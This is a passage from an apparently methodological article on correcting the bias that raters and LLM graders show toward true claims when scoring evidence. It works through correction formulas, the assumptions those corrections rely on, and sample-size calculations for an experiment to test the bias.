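|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.69 |

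The same argument scores twelve times as high when the model initially rated the answer unlikely as when it rated the answer likely. If the model tends to rate true answers as more likely from the start, the scores will be biased towards arguments for false answers, which is a correctness effect in reverse. Measuring the change in log odds, which corresponds to Baccini and Hartmann's likelihood ratio, would remove this problem.

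REV and RORA also require researchers to train models on suitable examples. Most of the recent benchmarks described earlier instead use LLM graders with written instructions. These graders are easier to set up and can be told to check facts, but an answer key can sway them, as Yeadon's physics experiment showed.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Developers often mix questions with known answers into a rating task to catch careless raters. In their trial rounds, Xing and colleagues included three such checks in every six questions. For one of the three, they removed the sentence that should have cited the passage, so the right answer was that no sentence fitted.

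Developers could mix in crossed items in the same way and use them to correct the totals. Let H be the share of good evidence that raters accept in the crossed items, and F the share of poor evidence, for claims of one type (true or false). If raters accept a share A of the evidence for ordinary claims of that type, the share that is really good is

g = (A − F) / (H − F).

The lenient rater in the earlier example accepted 82% of the evidence for true claims and 40% of the evidence for false ones. With the acceptance rates from the crossed items, the formula gives

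- true claims: (82 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 80%
- false claims: (40 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 40%.

These are the correct figures.

The method works badly for the skimming rater, who accepts 75% of the good evidence for true claims and 65% of the poor evidence. The formula divides by the 10-point difference between these rates, so a sampling error of 3 points in A becomes an error of 30 points in g. For the lenient rater, the same error would become 7.5 points.

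To correct individual scores on a graded scale, developers can fit a regression to the crossed items:

score = rater's leniency + β × evidence quality + δ × truth + noise.

The adjusted score is the original score minus δ × truth, where δ is the correctness effect and truth is +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one. With δ = 0.6 on a five-point scale, a score of 4 becomes 3.7 for a true claim and 4.3 for a false one.

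Estimating δ for each rater takes many items. Suppose a rater scores 20 true and 20 false crossed items, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point after allowing for evidence quality. The estimate then has a standard error of 0.32. If most raters have effects near 0.4, an estimate of 1.0 for one person is probably partly luck, and developers should move it towards the average. If the real effects vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best estimate for that person is

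0.4 + [0.2² / (0.2² + 0.32²)] × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.57.

Ordinary methods of adjusting for differences between raters don't correct a bias that most raters share. Xing and colleagues tried converting each person's helpfulness ratings to a common scale and then estimating how accurate each person was. This can correct for strict raters and for those who use only the middle of the scale, though it made little difference to their results. But if most raters favour true claims, the rare unbiased rater will disagree with the others, and such a method may treat that person as inaccurate.

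The regression makes several assumptions:

- The researchers know how good the evidence in the crossed items is.
- They know whether each ordinary claim is true.
- Raters treat crossed and ordinary items alike.
- The effect is about the same size across topics and levels of evidence quality.

The last assumption may often fail, because raters' beliefs about a claim probably affect their scores more when the evidence is ambiguous. If so, the correction would be too small if the crossed items had only very clear evidence.

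The correction can also be too large. If raters recognise every crossed claim as true or false, the effect on those items might be 25 points. If they recognise only 40% of the ordinary claims, the effect there would be about 10 points. Subtracting 25 would then leave a 15-point bias in favour of false claims.

A worse mistake is to estimate δ from the ordinary ratings without measuring evidence quality. The unbiased rater in the earlier example accepted evidence for true claims 18 points more often because that evidence was better. The regression would treat this gap as bias and remove it, so the system would lose credit for finding good sources.

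Raters act on their beliefs, which is one reason to adjust for what they believed rather than for what was true. But if researchers ask about belief after raters have read the evidence, good evidence may have changed the answer, and adjusting for belief would then remove part of that evidence's effect. Asking beforehand avoids this but draws attention to whether the claim is true, so researchers may prefer to ask a similar group of people who never see the evidence.

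### A direct test

Researchers could test whether knowing if a claim is true changes evidence scores by using obscure real claims in the crossed design described earlier, with blind and informed raters. Each rater would see only one version of a claim and say how strongly the source supports it. Researchers would then compare how much a claim's correctness affects the scores in each group.

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question with acceptance near 50%, this is about 10 percentage points. The calculation compares four averages: true and false claims, each with blind and informed raters. If each average comes from n independent ratings, the variance of the final difference is 4/n in squared standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% two-sided test, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors,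 and 2.80² is about 7.85. So

n = 4 × 7.85 / 0.2² = 785.

That makes 785 ratings in each of the four cells, or 3,140 in total, with good and poor evidence split evenly within each cell. If the estimated difference were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14, which would rule out a large bias but not a small one.

Ratings from the same person aren't independent. A strict rater is strict about both true and false claims, so strictness cancels out when researchers subtract that rater's scores for one from the scores for the other. But people may also differ in how much the answer key affects them, and collecting more ratings from the same few people won't average out those differences.

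Suppose differences in strictness account for 20% of the variance in scores, and each person rates 20 true and 20 false claims. Suppose also that the correctness effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of one person's measured effect is then

2 × 0.8 / 20 + 0.3² = 0.17.

With R people in each group, the variance of the difference between the groups is 2 × 0.17 / R. This must be at most 0.2² / 7.85 = 0.0051, so each group needs 67 people.

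Knowing the truth may also affect the scores for some claims more than others. If the standard deviation of this effect across claims is also 0.3 and the experiment uses 20 true and 20 false claims, the claims alone add 2 × 0.3² / 20 = 0.009 to the variance. This exceeds the limit of 0.0051, so no number of raters would give the experiment the desired power to generalise to new claims. With 100 claims of each type, the claims add only 0.0018.

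These invented figures lead to quite different experiments:

| What varies | Ratings per person | People per group | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only strictness | 40 | 32 | 2,560 |
| Strictness and correctness effect | 40 | 67 | 5,360 |
| Strictness and correctness effect | 200 | 42 | 16,800 |
| As above, plus claims (100 true, 100 false) | 40 | 104 | 8,320 |

Asking each person for 200 ratings instead of 40 triples the total number of ratings and reduces each group by only 25 people. Recruiting more people and writing more claims is usually better. Estimates from a pilot study could replace the guesses about how much people and claims vary.

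Invented subjects allow a smaller experiment. Since nobody can know when Carrowby's library opened, researchers can drop the blind group and tell half the raters that the claim is true and half that it is false. This leaves two averages to compare instead of four, so each needs 2 × 7.85 / 0.04 = 393 independent ratings. The total is 786, a quarter of the full design's, though repeated raters and claims would change both totals in the same way.

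To find out whether informed raters also read the evidence less carefully, researchers would have to test whether the effect of knowing the truth differs between good and poor evidence. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 12,560 ratings, four times as many as in the full design.
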